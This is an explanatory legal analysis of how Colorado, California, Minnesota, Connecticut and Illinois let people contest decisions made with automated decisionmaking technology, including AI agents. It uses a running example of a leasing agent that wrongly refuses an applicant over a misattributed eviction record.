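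Training reviewers is also more complicated when the software is an agent. The August draft required training in accurate and objective decision-making, in the information the software considers and in the subject of the decision. A leasing clerk who knows tenancies well may still be unable to tell from a log whether the agent misread a report or received a false one. The clerk would also need to know what each tool does and what the agent's instructions were.

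Developers must supply instructions for human review, where applicable. The August draft recommended that the instructions explain how to find out the software's reasoning and the main factors behind its output. It also required companies that build products on other companies' covered technology to obtain the original documentation and pass it on.

A company that builds its own agent may not receive these documents. Suppose the property company connects a general-purpose AI model to its leasing system. The model's provider may not have to give it any documentation, because a developer's disclosure duties depend on whether the technology was marketed, configured or licensed for consequential decisions. The property company is not a developer either if it uses the agent only for internal purposes. Its reviewer still needs information about the agent's uses and limitations, so the company would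 have to produce that information itself.

The reviewer must not "default to the system output". If the system produces only a score, the reviewer can comply by reading the application before looking at the score. With an agent, the reviewer may follow the output without noticing, because a reviewer who starts with the agent's summary has already accepted its choice of evidence, even if they then disagree with its conclusion.

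The August draft went further and barred ADMT from assisting in the review. A reviewer faced with sixty log entries might still have been able to use an AI tool to summarise them, because the Act's definition of ADMT excludes some tools that an individual uses solely to summarise information. The reviewer probably could not have used a tool that identified the most likely mistake, because that tool would be making an inference.

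Finally, the reviewer needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, its categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it. The deployer does not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. The definition refers to "the output" in the singular, but an agent produces many outputs on the way to a decision. The principal factor behind the refusal was the eviction record, but a reviewer who knew only this would not learn that the agent had matched the record to the applicant by name alone.

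The Act can be read more widely, because its definition of ADMT includes outputs used to guide or assist a decision, and the name match guided the refusal. On this reading, the reviewer would also need to understand the match. The review would be more useful but longer and more expensive, so a deployer could argue that a full review of a complicated agent was not commercially reasonable. That argument would not necessarily succeed, particularly where somebody had lost a home, because the August draft treated cost as only one of several factors.

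### Deadlines and pauses

The August draft gave deployers ten days to acknowledge a request for review and 45 days from receiving it to complete the review and respond. The response had to state whether the reviewer confirmed or overrode the decision, what kind of review took place, and which factors and reasons led to the result. The reasons had to address the person's evidence rather than repeat a general description of how the software works.

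An applicant who asked for a review on the day the disclosure arrived could still wait 75 days in total, 30 for the disclosure and 45 for the review. Barnes & Thornburg and PYMNTS do not mention a review deadline in their summaries of the adopted rules. Deployers should treat the 45 days as a proposal until they have checked the adopted text.

Pausing the outcome could reduce the harm from such a delay. The August draft required a pause, "where possible", both while the deployer corrected the person's data and during human review. The National Law Review's summary of the October draft mentions only the pause during data correction, so it is unclear from that summary whether the department had dropped the pause during human review. Neither Barnes & Thornburg nor PYMNTS mentions a duty to pause in the adopted rules.

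A pause would help some people much more than others. A tenant whose landlord had declined to renew the lease could stay in the apartment during the review, and someone whose bank planned to close their account could keep using it. The refused applicant has no lease to continue, so a pause would help them only if the company kept the apartment vacant. But the duty to pause would begin only after the applicant made a request, and by then the agent had already given the apartment to somebody else.

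"Where possible" would also need interpretation. Holding an apartment for 45 days might be technically possible but expensive for the landlord and unfair to the next applicant. The August draft did not specify whether a deployer could consider that expense or unfairness.

### Objections from businesses and consumer advocates

The department revised its August proposal after receiving more than sixty comments by 4 September, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The October draft refined the duties on disclosure and human review and clarified the responsibilities of companies that supply or use third-party technology. The company that makes the decision would remain responsible, so a landlord could not avoid a request for review by referring the applicant to the AI agent's supplier.

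Participants at the hearing on 26 October disagreed about whether the rules should judge a review meaningful by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome, according to Legal 500. The August draft had defined a meaningful review as one that "could change" the outcome, and said that a full reversal indicates that the review was meaningful.

The "could change" test is useful because it rules out reviews in which the reviewer has no real choice. A reversal is weaker evidence of a good review, because a reviewer who studies the court file and correctly confirms a refusal has done the job as well as one who overturns a mistake. The draft did not treat a confirmed decision as evidence of a poor review, but a regulator that relied heavily on reversals might encourage companies to reverse a few inexpensive decisions to make their process look effective.

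Some commenters wanted more flexibility in correcting data and repeating decisions. This request has some merit for agents, because a second run may differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the correction. The applicant would often learn more from a human decision based on the corrected file. But flexibility could also let a deployer correct the record and leave the refusal in place.

Businesses also objected to the timetable. The Attorney General's office responded in a cover letter that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, replied that this promise would not bind the office. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. As alternatives, it suggested a grace period or staged deadlines that began with the duties of greatest impact, such as human review.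 It also asked the department to publish an estimate of the costs.

The complaint about time is reasonable for the detailed rules, which the department adopted only in November. But deployers have known the statutory definition of meaningful human review since May, so they could already have chosen and trained reviewers and given them access to the relevant systems.

Consumer advocates at the hearing warned against changes that could weaken consumers' position, and EPIC urged stronger rules. The details of the rules matter to them because the statute's phrase "commercially reasonable" already lets a deployer refuse review on grounds of cost. People's protection therefore depends largely on who must prove that cost and how strong the evidence must be.

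### Schools, creditors and exempt organisations

Schools and colleges subject to the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on student records, can use their usual channels for the notices and disclosures the Colorado Act requires. They can also meet its requirements on correction and review through their existing records procedures and any district complaint or appeal process, as long as the process gives students or parents a reasonable way to request a correction and, where applicable, reconsideration.

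Students may have a weaker right than tenants, because the statute does not expressly require a school's existing appeal process to meet the definition of meaningful human review. A college could therefore use an agent to set scholarships and send complaints to a committee with no training in how the agent worked. A private school that is not subject to FERPA cannot rely on its existing process instead. The August draft included such a school, which rejects an applicant partly because of predictions drawn from social media, and required it to send the full disclosure.

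Creditors get a narrower concession, which lets them rely on their federal notice. That notice may include a short statement that ADMT materially influenced the decision, with instructions for exercising the person's rights. The concession covers only notices and disclosures, so a borrower who is refused credit can still ask for a correction and a human review.

The August draft extended this approach beyond creditors to any deployer that must send a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In its example, an employer uses software and consumer reports to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. The employer could send each of the other 77 one combined notice if the notice explained their Colorado rights. A landlord who refused someone because of a screening report could also send a combined notice. But if a bank used software to send a credit card debt to collections and gave no federal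 notice, it would have to give the full Colorado disclosure.

At the October hearing, financial companies asked for more than this, objecting to duplicate or conflicting requirements and supporting an exemption for consumer reports like the one in Colorado's general privacy law. Such an exemption could hurt people like the refused applicant, whose problem began with a consumer report. That applicant might be left with only the federal right to dispute the report.

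The Colorado ADMT Act lists health care as a covered field, but according to Mondaq, it generally exempts organisations covered by the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal health privacy law. These organisations include most hospitals, doctors and health insurers. A patient may therefore have no right under the Act to a human review when a hospital's AI agent cancels their treatment.

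The Act also has separate provisions for insurers and medical devices. Insurance is a covered field, but an insurer does not necessarily owe a policyholder a review. In the August draft's example of a denied home insurance claim, the insurer owes the disclosure because it is subject to the Act.

Mondaq reports that, according to the cover letter to the October draft, the Act does not apply to state and local governments. The department encouraged them to comply voluntarily when they provide essential services. On this interpretation, if a county's AI agent stopped someone's benefits, that person could not use the Act to demand a review from the county, even though public benefits are on the list. They would have to rely on the benefits programme's own appeal procedures.

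## California: the opt-out and the human appeal exception

Colorado gives people a right to human review after software has contributed to a decision to turn them down. California's rules apply earlier, giving people a right to opt out of the use of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) for a significant decision. A business can offer a human appeal instead of the opt-out, so people have a right to that appeal only if the business chooses to rely on this exception. If a landlord accepts opt-outs, an applicant who doesn't opt out and is mistakenly refused can't demand that a person reconsider the decision.

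Section 7221 of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA)'s binding *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) treats the appeal only as one of three exceptions to the opt-out. Summaries can make the appeal sound mandatory. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope*, a law firm's guide, says businesses must give consumers the opportunity to appeal and request human review, although it later mentions that offering an appeal can replace the opt-out.

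### Notice before use

A business must give people a "Pre-use Notice" no later than when it collects the personal information that the software will process. If it collected the information earlier for another purpose, it must give the notice before the software processes it. A landlord that buys an AI leasing agent in March therefore can't run it on a waiting list compiled in January until it has notified the people on the list.

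The notice must be prominent, easy to understand and specific about the purpose. A landlord, for example, would have to mention the decision about the apartment, because saying that the software will "make a significant decision" is too vague. The notice must also explain how to opt out and how to ask for information later, and state that the business may not retaliate against people for using their rights. A business that relies on the human appeal exception must explain how to appeal instead of how to opt out. A business that relies on another exception must identify it.

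The business can put further details behind a link, including the categories of personal information that affect the output, the type of output and how the business uses it. Under the regulations, the explanation of use may include, for example, the role of any employee who takes part but does too little to meet the human involvement test. The business must also describe how it makes decisions about people who opt out, unless an exception applies. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would weaken its security, fraud prevention or physical safety measures.

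An agent makes the list of categories harder to write because it may choose what to look up. If the landlord's notice mentions income, rental history and screening reports, but the agent also searches the web for an applicant's name and reads their social media posts, the notice would be incomplete. The landlord could limit the agent's tools to the sources in the notice, or describe more sources than the agent usually needs, but a broader notice would tell applicants less about what affects them.

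A business doesn't have to send a new notice for each use. An employer whose software allocates work every day can give employees one notice about it, and a business with several tools can cover them all in one notice if it includes the required information for each.

### How a person opts out

The business must offer at least two ways to opt out, and at least one must match how it mainly deals with people. If it mainly deals with them online, the notice must link to an interactive form, and the link's title must state what the person is opting out of. A cookie banner alone is not enough.

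The business can't require an account or formal proof of identity for an opt-out request. It may ask only for the information it needs to find the person's records, and it must give the person a way to confirm that the request has been processed. It can refuse a request that it reasonably believes is fraudulent if it documents that belief and explains it to the person. After an opt-out, it must generally wait at least 12 months before asking the person to accept the same technology again.

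People can also give someone else signed permission to opt out for them. The regulations call this representative an "authorized agent", which means a person or a business, so a personal AI assistant could not hold this role, although the company that runs it might.

An opt-out does not clearly guarantee a decision without software. The landlord could let the same agent collect the documents and write a recommendation, then have a clerk who meets the human involvement test decide. The landlord would argue that the agent no longer replaces a human, so it is no longer ADMT. The applicant could reply that section 7221 prohibits processing their information with "that ADMT", and that the landlord is still using the same product. The regulations do not settle this, so a cautious landlord would not use the agent on that application at all.

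### Stopping an agent partway through

If a person opts out before processing begins, the business must not process their information with that technology. The leasing agent therefore can't read the application or order a screening report. The landlord has to check for opt-outs before giving the agent a file, which is simple if the opt-out form and the application are in the same portal but harder if the applicant opts out by phone.

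If processing has already begun, the business must stop as soon as feasible and within 15 business days. It must also notify everyone to whom it has made the information available for processing with that technology, and instruct them to stop within the same period. If the technology is an AI agent, those notified might include the company that hosts the AI model and a contractor whose own agent handles part of the work.

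Suppose an applicant opts out after the leasing agent has ordered the screening report but before it has sent a refusal. The landlord must find that applicant's task, cancel its remaining steps and stop any other agent working on it. An employee can then take over. A landlord that can only switch the agent off for everyone may hesitate to do so for one person, so it would be wise to build a way to stop individual tasks before using the agent.

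The landlord also has to decide what to do with information the agent has saved. An earlier draft of the regulations expressly barred a business from using or retaining information that the technology had already processed. The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted that sentence as unnecessary, reasoning that a business that stops processing already can't do either. On that view, the agent should not keep a summary of the applicant in its memory. But the deleted sentence would also have covered the application, which the clerk needs to make a decision. A more workable reading is that the landlord can't keep using the information through the agent.

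The landlord must stop the processing as soon as feasibly possible, and within 15 business days at most, so the deadline does not entitle it to let the leasing agent finish. But the agent needs only minutes, and section 7221 does not require a business to reverse steps that the technology has already completed. If the refusal has gone out and somebody else has signed the lease, an opt-out only prevents further processing. Opting out is more useful against an agent that works on a file for months, such as one that reorders a waiting list every week.

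### Access to an explanation

Under section 7222, a person can ask how a business used ADMT in a decision about them. The business must explain its specific purpose for using ADMT, the logic of the technology, and the outcome. The explanation of the logic must let the person understand how the technology turned their information into an output, and may include the output itself. The business must also explain how it used the output and disclose any plan to use it for another significant decision. For example, a landlord that plans to reuse a low score when the applicant applies for a different apartment must disclose that plan to an applicant who asks.

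The person has to prove who they are. The business must confirm receipt within 10 business days and answer within 45 calendar days, or within 90 if it explains why it needs more time.

Colorado requires an explanation of an adverse outcome even if the person doesn't request one. California's first proposal also required a notice to people who had received an adverse significant decision, but the California Privacy Protection Agency removed it to reduce the number of notices. The agency reasoned that people would still learn about their rights from the Pre-use Notice. But people see that notice while filling in an application, and an applicant who gets a short refusal by email three weeks later may not remember it.

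An agent's explanation can also be less specific than a scoring tool's. If a business used ADMT on someone more than four times within 12 months, it may summarise the outputs and describe the factors that affected them on average. This makes sense for software that assigns an employee's shifts every day, but a landlord might argue that each of an AI leasing agent's sixty steps was a separate use. The landlord could then send a summary that omits the step where the agent attributed someone else's eviction to the applicant. The applicant has the better argument, because section 7222 concerns the use of ADMT to make a significant decision, and the landlord made only one such decision.

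### The appeal a business can offer instead

To qualify for the human appeal exception, a business must designate a human reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the technology's output and has authority to change the decision. The reviewer must analyse the output and any other information relevant to changing the decision. They must also consider whatever the consumer submits to support the appeal, and may look at other sources.

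The regulations let a consumer submit documents or other information. A rejected tenant could send a court record, a letter from a former landlord or an explanation of why the eviction was someone else's. The business must clearly describe how to appeal and keep the steps to a minimum. Unlike an opt-out, an appeal requires the person to prove their identity. As with an access request, the business has 10 business days to confirm receipt and 45 calendar days to respond, or up to 90 if it explains the delay.

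These requirements are less detailed than Colorado's definition of meaningful human review. Section 7221 does not expressly require the reviewer to consult primary evidence or avoid defaulting to the output. The reviewer can be the person who configured the agent, and may use another AI tool to check its work. The business does not have to suspend the decision during the appeal, and the section does not separately require it to give reasons for the result.

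Colorado lets a deployer refuse a review that would not be commercially reasonable, but California's section 7221 has no such limit. A Californian business that finds appeals too expensive can stop offering them, but it must then let people opt out unless another exception applies. The same rule applies if its appeals don't meet the requirements, for example because the reviewer can only recommend a change to somebody else. Refusing opt-outs would then violate the regulations, even for people who never tried to appeal.

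Many companies with fast AI agents will probably prefer to offer appeals, because they would need employees only for people who receive a bad result, remember the notice and decide to object. With an opt-out, employees must make the decision from the beginning for everyone who asks. Because each business chooses which to offer, two people applying for similar apartments may have different rights.

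### Hiring, admissions, work and pay

The other two exceptions let a business refuse opt-outs without offering an appeal. The first covers decisions about hiring or admission to an academic or vocational programme. The business must use the technology solely to assess the person's ability to perform at work or in the programme. The technology must work for that purpose and not unlawfully discriminate based on protected characteristics, such as race or sex.

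The second exception applies when a business uses the technology solely to allocate work to employees or to determine their pay. The technology must meet the same conditions of working properly and not discriminating.

| Decision | Can the business refuse an opt-out without offering an appeal? |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes, if the technology meets the conditions and assesses only ability to perform at work |
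| Admission to an educational programme | Yes, if it meets the conditions and assesses only ability to perform in the programme |
| Allocating work to employees, or setting pay | Yes, if it meets the conditions and the business uses it only for that purpose |
| Promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal at work | No |
| Granting a diploma, or suspending or expelling a student | No |
| Housing, financial services and health care | No |

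A rejected job applicant may therefore have no way to reach a human under these rules. The employer still has to send the Pre-use Notice and answer an access request, so the applicant could learn why an agent rejected them but be unable to make anyone reconsider. An employee whom software selects for dismissal is better protected, because the employer must offer either an opt-out or an appeal.

The word "solely" limits what a hiring agent can do. An employer could use one to set a coding test and mark the answers. If the agent also compared applicants' salary expectations and chose the cheapest, it would be assessing more than ability. Predicting which applicants will soon look for another job would probably cause the same problem, because the regulations exclude an interest in other jobs from "performance at work". They also exclude union membership and where people go off duty. An agent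 with web access can easily find such information, so an employer that relies on this exception needs to control what the agent takes into account.

The first proposal set stricter conditions. The technology had to be necessary for the purpose, and the business had to have evaluated it and adopted policies, procedures and training to make sure that it worked and didn't discriminate. The California Privacy Protection Agency replaced these requirements with the present conditions to make the exceptions easier to use. An employer can't rely on the exception if its agent discriminates unlawfully, however carefully it tested the agent. But it can claim the exception without any testing until somebody shows that the agent fails or discriminates, and a single rejected applicant will rarely have enough information to do that.

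### The apartment with an opt-out

The property company from the earlier example also rents out apartments in Sacramento. Suppose it has decided to accept opt-outs. Someone applying for an apartment reads the notice and uses the link to opt out. The application then goes to a leasing clerk instead of the agent.

The clerk orders a screening report and finds the eviction case of another person with the same name as the applicant. The clerk might notice that the date of birth is wrong or call the applicant, but if hurried, might refuse the application as the agent would have done. The applicant would then have no right to appeal under the ADMT rules or to request an explanation under section 7222, because the company didn't use ADMT for the decision.

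An applicant who opts out may also lose the apartment to someone who applied an hour later, if the agent approves that person and they sign the lease before the clerk opens the first file. The regulations set no deadline for deciding an opted-out application. They prohibit retaliation, so the company could not deliberately delay these applications as a punishment, but a delay that happens only because people read more slowly than software would be harder to challenge. The company could hold the apartment until the clerk has decided, though section 7221 does not require it to.

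### The same application with an appeal

Now suppose the company relies on the human appeal exception, so its notice explains how to appeal but offers no opt-out. As in the Denver example, the agent refuses the applicant on Monday because of the eviction, and someone else signs the lease on Tuesday.

On Wednesday, the rejected applicant uses the instructions in the original notice to appeal, attaching proof of their date of birth. The reviewer must consider this evidence and has authority to change the refusal to an approval. If the court file shows a different date, the mistake is clear. An appeal can correct an error that the hurried clerk in the opt-out example would have missed, because the applicant now knows about the refusal and can respond to it.

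The company may take up to 45 days to answer an appeal, or up to 90 if it explains the delay. An applicant who first asks for an explanation may wait just as long for that, so the two requests together could take up to 180 days. Appealing immediately is quicker, but the applicant might then have to guess what the agent found.

A reviewer can approve a rental application on appeal when the apartment is no longer available. If the company then says it has no vacancies, the applicant probably can't appeal that answer, because the regulations' definition of a significant decision excludes housing decisions based solely on availability. The appeal could still help with the next vacancy if the company keeps the approval and corrects its records.

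California's separate right to correct personal information may help with those records. A business that corrects an error must keep later data broker deliveries from overwriting the correction. If the business got the information from somebody else, it must name the source to the consumer or tell the source about the mistake. The applicant could then pursue the screening firm before it reports the same eviction to another landlord.

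In either version, the company might argue that the California Consumer Privacy Act doesn't cover part of the case. The act exempts some uses of consumer reports that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates, and a tenant screening report can be a consumer report. The exemption would not necessarily cover the applicant's income documents or references, which came from elsewhere. The ADMT rules don't specify how to treat an agent that combines the two. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed references to the act's data exemptions from its definition of a significant decision because it considered the act clear enough without them.

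### Why the agency narrowed its drafts

The CPPA first invited comments in February 2023, according to its rulemaking page, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. The agency published its formal proposal on 22 November 2024 and a narrower version on 9 May 2025. Its board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September.

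The CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) defined ADMT as technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or substantially facilitates it. It also included separate rules for using personal information to train ADMT and for some kinds of profiling, such as profiling for behavioural advertising. The final ADMT rules omit both, and their list of significant decisions no longer includes insurance, criminal justice, or essential goods and services.

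CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the proposal conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. Other commenters asked for a definition closer to those in other jurisdictions. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) said it agreed to a narrower definition mainly to concentrate on higher-risk uses without human involvement, simplify the rules for businesses "at this time", and bring them closer to other privacy laws. In May 2025, it added Colorado's general privacy rules and a recent EU court judgment to its file, according to its *Notice of Modifications to Proposed Text* (2025).

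California's attempt to align with other states has partly failed. Colorado's ADMT Act, which came a year later, covers tools that assist a human decision, so a company operating in California and Colorado still has to apply two tests.

The agency estimated that 10% of businesses, or 5,233 firms, would have to comply with the narrower ADMT rules. This is a rough figure based on the agency's own knowledge of how businesses use the technology. It also estimated that the changes to the whole package of regulations would cut direct costs over ten years from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. The ADMT rules account for only about $448 million of the remaining cost and cybersecurity audits for 71%, so the total saving is a poor measure of how much businesses gained from the narrower definition of ADMT.

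In one change unfavorable to businesses, the agency dropped a proposed exception that would have let them refuse opt-outs for security, fraud prevention and safety. It had intended the exception only for certain kinds of profiling, which it had also removed from the rules. It decided that businesses could protect themselves by offering appeals and rejecting fraudulent opt-outs. If the California rules apply, a bank whose AI agent denies someone a financial service on suspicion of fraud must therefore offer an opt-out or an appeal. The bank will almost certainly choose the appeal, because a fraudster would want to opt out of the automated check.

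The CPPA also deleted its definition of artificial intelligence. One commenter feared that companies would then describe their systems as AI and claim to be exempt. The agency disagreed, because the rules apply to any technology that meets the definition of ADMT. An AI agent that meets that definition is covered even though the rules never mention agents.

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, objected to the change from "facilitate" to "replace". It argued that the opt-out now appeared to cover only decisions that fully replace human judgement, and that companies could avoid the rules by having people monitor the software in name only. The agency received 575 pages of comments from 70 entities in the latest round but decided no further changes were necessary.

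The human involvement test partly addresses this objection. An employee who watches an agent's log and can switch the agent off does not meet the test for a refusal they never examined. Consumer Watchdog's concern is harder to dismiss when an employee opens every file but nearly always follows the agent. The test sets no minimum review time and does not require the employee to record their analysis, so the agency would need other evidence, such as how long each file stayed open, to show that the employee had not really analysed the files.

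## How other states let people contest automated decisions

Outside Colorado and California, people who want to contest an automated decision mostly have to rely on their state's general privacy law, if it has one. These laws regulate "profiling", meaning automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person, such as their finances, reliability or behaviour. Depending on the state, a person may be able to opt out of profiling, find out why it led to a refusal, or have the business correct its data and decide again.

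### Opting out of profiling

Many of these laws are modeled on the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington's legislature never passed. They commonly let people opt out of profiling for decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", such as whether to offer someone housing, a loan or insurance. Utah's law, as enacted, has no such right.

Some states, including Delaware and New Hampshire, limit the opt-out to "solely automated" decisions, while Virginia's law refers simply to "decisions". The leasing agent in the earlier example refuses applicants by itself, so an applicant could opt out under either wording. But if a Delaware landlord had a clerk approve each refusal, the landlord could argue that the decisions were no longer solely automated, even if the clerk approved two hundred an hour. In Virginia the clerk's approval would make no difference, because the agent's profiling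 would still have contributed to the decision.

Connecticut used the same wording as Delaware until 1 July 2026, when the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) removed the word "solely". People there can now opt out even if humans help make the decision, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Privacy and Cybersecurity Client Alert*. The act still refers to an "automated decision" without defining it, so a landlord whose clerk reads every file might claim that the clerk made the decision. That argument looks weak because, if it were right, removing "solely" would have changed very little.

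Minnesota requires businesses to comply with an opt-out as soon as feasible but allows them up to 45 days, so a fast agent may finish its work before the opt-out takes effect, as in California. Opting out also takes effort. In Minnesota and Connecticut, people can use a browser setting to tell every website at once that they refuse targeted advertising and the sale of their data, but businesses don't have to treat that signal as an opt-out from profiling, so someone looking for an apartment would have to contact each landlord separately.

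### Colorado's three levels of human involvement

Colorado had a profiling opt-out before it had the ADMT Act. It comes from the Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules*, which took effect in July 2023, avoid the all-or-nothing test of "solely automated" by sorting processing into three levels:

- **Solely automated processing** has no human review, oversight, involvement or intervention.
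- **Human reviewed automated processing** has a person who looks at it, but without enough engagement to reach the next level.
- **Human involved automated processing** has a person who meaningfully considers the data or the output and has authority to change or influence the outcome.

A business must honour opt-outs from the first two levels. It may refuse an opt-out from human-involved processing, but must then explain how it used the profiling and what the human did.

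The middle level covers the clerk who approves two hundred refusals an hour. It probably also covers an employee who only watches the agent's log, because watching is a form of oversight. A Colorado landlord can't refuse an opt-out on the basis of either arrangement, though a Delaware landlord might be able to. The top level is still easier to meet than the ADMT Act's standard for a reviewer. Authority to "influence" the outcome is enough, so an employee who can only make recommendations to a manager might qualify.

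The rules also require a business to offer the opt-out at or before the time of the profiling. The Colorado Department of Law's *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-9.03*, the rule on notices, requires the business to explain in plain language the logic of the profiling and the role of any human. If the business has tested the system for accuracy, fairness or bias, it must disclose the results.

Businesses must carry out a data protection assessment before profiling that presents certain foreseeable risks, and Colorado Department of Law rules apply this duty at all three levels of human involvement. A company that profiles tenants may still have to examine its system before anyone complains, even though the ADMT Act dropped the annual impact assessment. The privacy act excludes job applicants, so this duty does not protect them.

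These rules don't give people a right to a new decision. Someone who didn't opt out and was refused an apartment can get a copy of the final profiling decision and the inferences behind it, but must use the ADMT Act to make the landlord reconsider.

### Minnesota: reasons, correction and a new decision

Minnesota's privacy act, which has applied since 31 July 2025, goes further by giving people a right to question the result of a profiling decision. Byte Back described this right as novel when the legislature passed the act in May 2024.

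In Minnesota, if a business profiled someone for a significant decision, that person can question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Consumer Personal Data Rights*, section 325M.14). Where feasible, the business must also say what the person could have done to get a different decision and what they could do next time.

A landlord who uses a scoring tool can often answer that last question by changing one input, such as the applicant's income, and checking whether the score passes. An agent's result may change on a second run for reasons unrelated to the changed input, so a landlord who uses one could say that reliable advice was not feasible.

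If the decision rested on inaccurate data, the person can have the data corrected and the decision re-evaluated. An applicant has a strong case for this if the agent refused them because of somebody else's eviction, but not if it refused them for moving four times in three years and they really did move that often. In the second case, the applicant can question whether frequent moves make someone a bad tenant, but the statute does not require the landlord to decide again.

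The Minnesota Attorney General's public guide, *Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act (“MCDPA”)*, describes the right as one to "question" or contest the decision. People can use the office's *MCDPA Template Letter* to ask a business to review the outcome. Ignoring such a letter would be risky for the business, but the statute requires a new decision only when the data was wrong.

The right to question applies to profiling for "decisions", so in this respect it is broader than Minnesota's opt-out, which applies only to profiling for "automated decisions". If a landlord's clerk refuses an applicant after seeing a score of 41 out of 100, the applicant can demand the reasons even if the landlord argues that the clerk's decision was not automated.

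The applicant has to ask, though. Colorado's ADMT Act requires the landlord to send an explanation with a refusal, but section 325M.14 does not, so an applicant who never suspects that software was involved is unlikely to use the right.

The business has 45 days to respond and can take another 45 if it explains why. It must also offer an internal appeal against a refusal to act on the person's request, such as a refusal to disclose the reasons, but not a general appeal against losing the apartment. The business has 45 days to answer the appeal and can extend that by 60. A renter could wait 195 days for the two answers, not counting the time taken to write the appeal. If the answer is still unsatisfactory, the business must explain how to complain to the Attorney General.

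Many people have no such right. The act's definition of "consumer" excludes anyone acting in a commercial or employment context, according to a 2025 bill on LegiPlex that reprints the definition. Small businesses, as the US Small Business Administration defines them, have to follow little more than a ban on selling sensitive data without consent, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The agency's size limits vary by industry, and some allow tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue, so a landlord with hundreds of apartments might count as small.

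### Connecticut: a new decision only for housing

Connecticut's amended privacy act gives people a similar right to question a result, learn the reason for it and review the data. But the whole Connecticut right applies only "if feasible", whereas Minnesota puts that limit only on the advice about getting a different decision. A Connecticut landlord using a poorly documented AI agent could argue that explaining a refusal isn't feasible.

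The right to a new decision covers only housing. A borrower refused a loan because of a wrong income figure can have the figure corrected under the general right to correct personal data, but the act doesn't require the lender to reconsider the application.

Housing is also one of the few listed fields still largely covered despite the exemptions. The definition of a significant decision includes insurance, health care, lending, education and employment, but the act exempts insurers, most hospitals and doctors, higher education institutions and many banks. It also exempts data about job applicants that an employer uses in that context. Nonprofit organisations are exempt too, so a tenant of a charitable housing association has no rights under the act.

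The act covers an unusually wide range of commercial landlords. It applies to any business that handles sensitive data, including Social Security numbers, unless it does so only to complete payments. A landlord with a dozen apartments in Hartford who collects these numbers for background checks would probably have to comply, unlike a similar landlord in Sacramento.

The mistaken eviction is harder to correct in Connecticut than it first appears. The act's definition of personal data excludes information lawfully available from government records, and a landlord might argue that this covers an eviction case in a court file. The applicant could reply that no court record links the case to them, because the screening firm or the agent made that link. As in California, the landlord might also rely on an exemption for consumer reports, which would leave the applicant to dispute the report under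 federal law.

Connecticut also changed its right of access in a way that may help people challenge agents. The right now covers "any inferences" a business has derived from someone's data, and the act treats these as part of the data. An agent draws many inferences before it decides. It may conclude that a rental applicant is likely to leave early, save that conclusion and use it in the next step. The applicant could ask to see the conclusion and argue that it is incorrect personal data that the landlord has to correct. The landlord would probably answer that a prediction can't be incorrect before the date it concerns.

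People in Connecticut can also ask whether a business is profiling them for a significant decision, which helps those who suspect software was involved. Since 1 August 2026, businesses have had to assess the impact of some of their profiling, according to Foley & Lardner's *Connecticut Dramatically Expands Its Data Privacy Act*.

### Whether a human has to decide again

Minnesota and Connecticut both give people the right to have a decision re-evaluated on corrected data. Neither statute specifies who must re-evaluate it, so a landlord can correct the file and run the same agent again without human review.

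A second run by the agent may be enough for the applicant with the wrong eviction record. Once the record is removed, the agent could approve the application within minutes, probably sooner than a busy employee would. A second run is less useful when the agent made the mistake. Suppose the court file correctly states that a judge dismissed an eviction case, but the agent reads it as an eviction. The agent's note is inaccurate data about the applicant, so the applicant has a good argument for a new decision. But the agent could misread the file again, and the landlord would still have carried out a re-evaluation.

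An agent could also handle the earlier step of deciding whether the data was wrong. Minnesota's right applies if the decision "is determined to have been based upon inaccurate personal data", but the statute doesn't say who determines this. Neither state requires a human to hear the internal appeal. In principle, a company could use software to refuse the applicant, handle the request, refuse again and decide the appeal, so the first human to read the applicant's evidence might work for the Attorney General.

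### Notice without an appeal

Some laws on automated hiring require employers to tell people about the software but give them no way to have the result reconsidered. Governor Ned Lamont signed Senate Bill 5, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), on 27 May 2026, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*. The bill requires an employer that deploys covered technology on or after 1 October 2027 to give written notice before it makes an employment decision. The notice must name the product, explain its purpose, and describe the categories and sources of personal data and how the technology will assess that data.

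This is more detail than a rejected applicant often gets, but it comes before the decision, so it can't include the reason for the rejection. The employment provisions don't give applicants a right to a reason, a correction or reconsideration. An applicant who suspects discrimination can still make a complaint, and the employer's use of the technology is not a defense. The commission or court may consider whether the employer tested for bias.

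The law also leaves room for dispute about dates. "Deploy" means to put the technology into use, so an employer that started using a hiring agent in September 2027 might argue it never has to give the notice. The Attorney General could answer that the employer puts the agent into use each time the agent assesses an applicant. Until the end of 2027, the Attorney General may give employers 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Employers will also have to disclose AI's part in layoffs, according to the CHRO Association's *Connecticut's New AI Law Puts Employers on Notice*.

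Illinois took a similar approach in House Bill 3773, which has applied since 1 January 2026. Employers must tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and must not use it in a way that results in unlawful discrimination. Someone who believes this has happened can file a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights. But the law gives no comparable recourse to an applicant whom an agent confused with somebody else, if the mistake had nothing to do with a protected characteristic.

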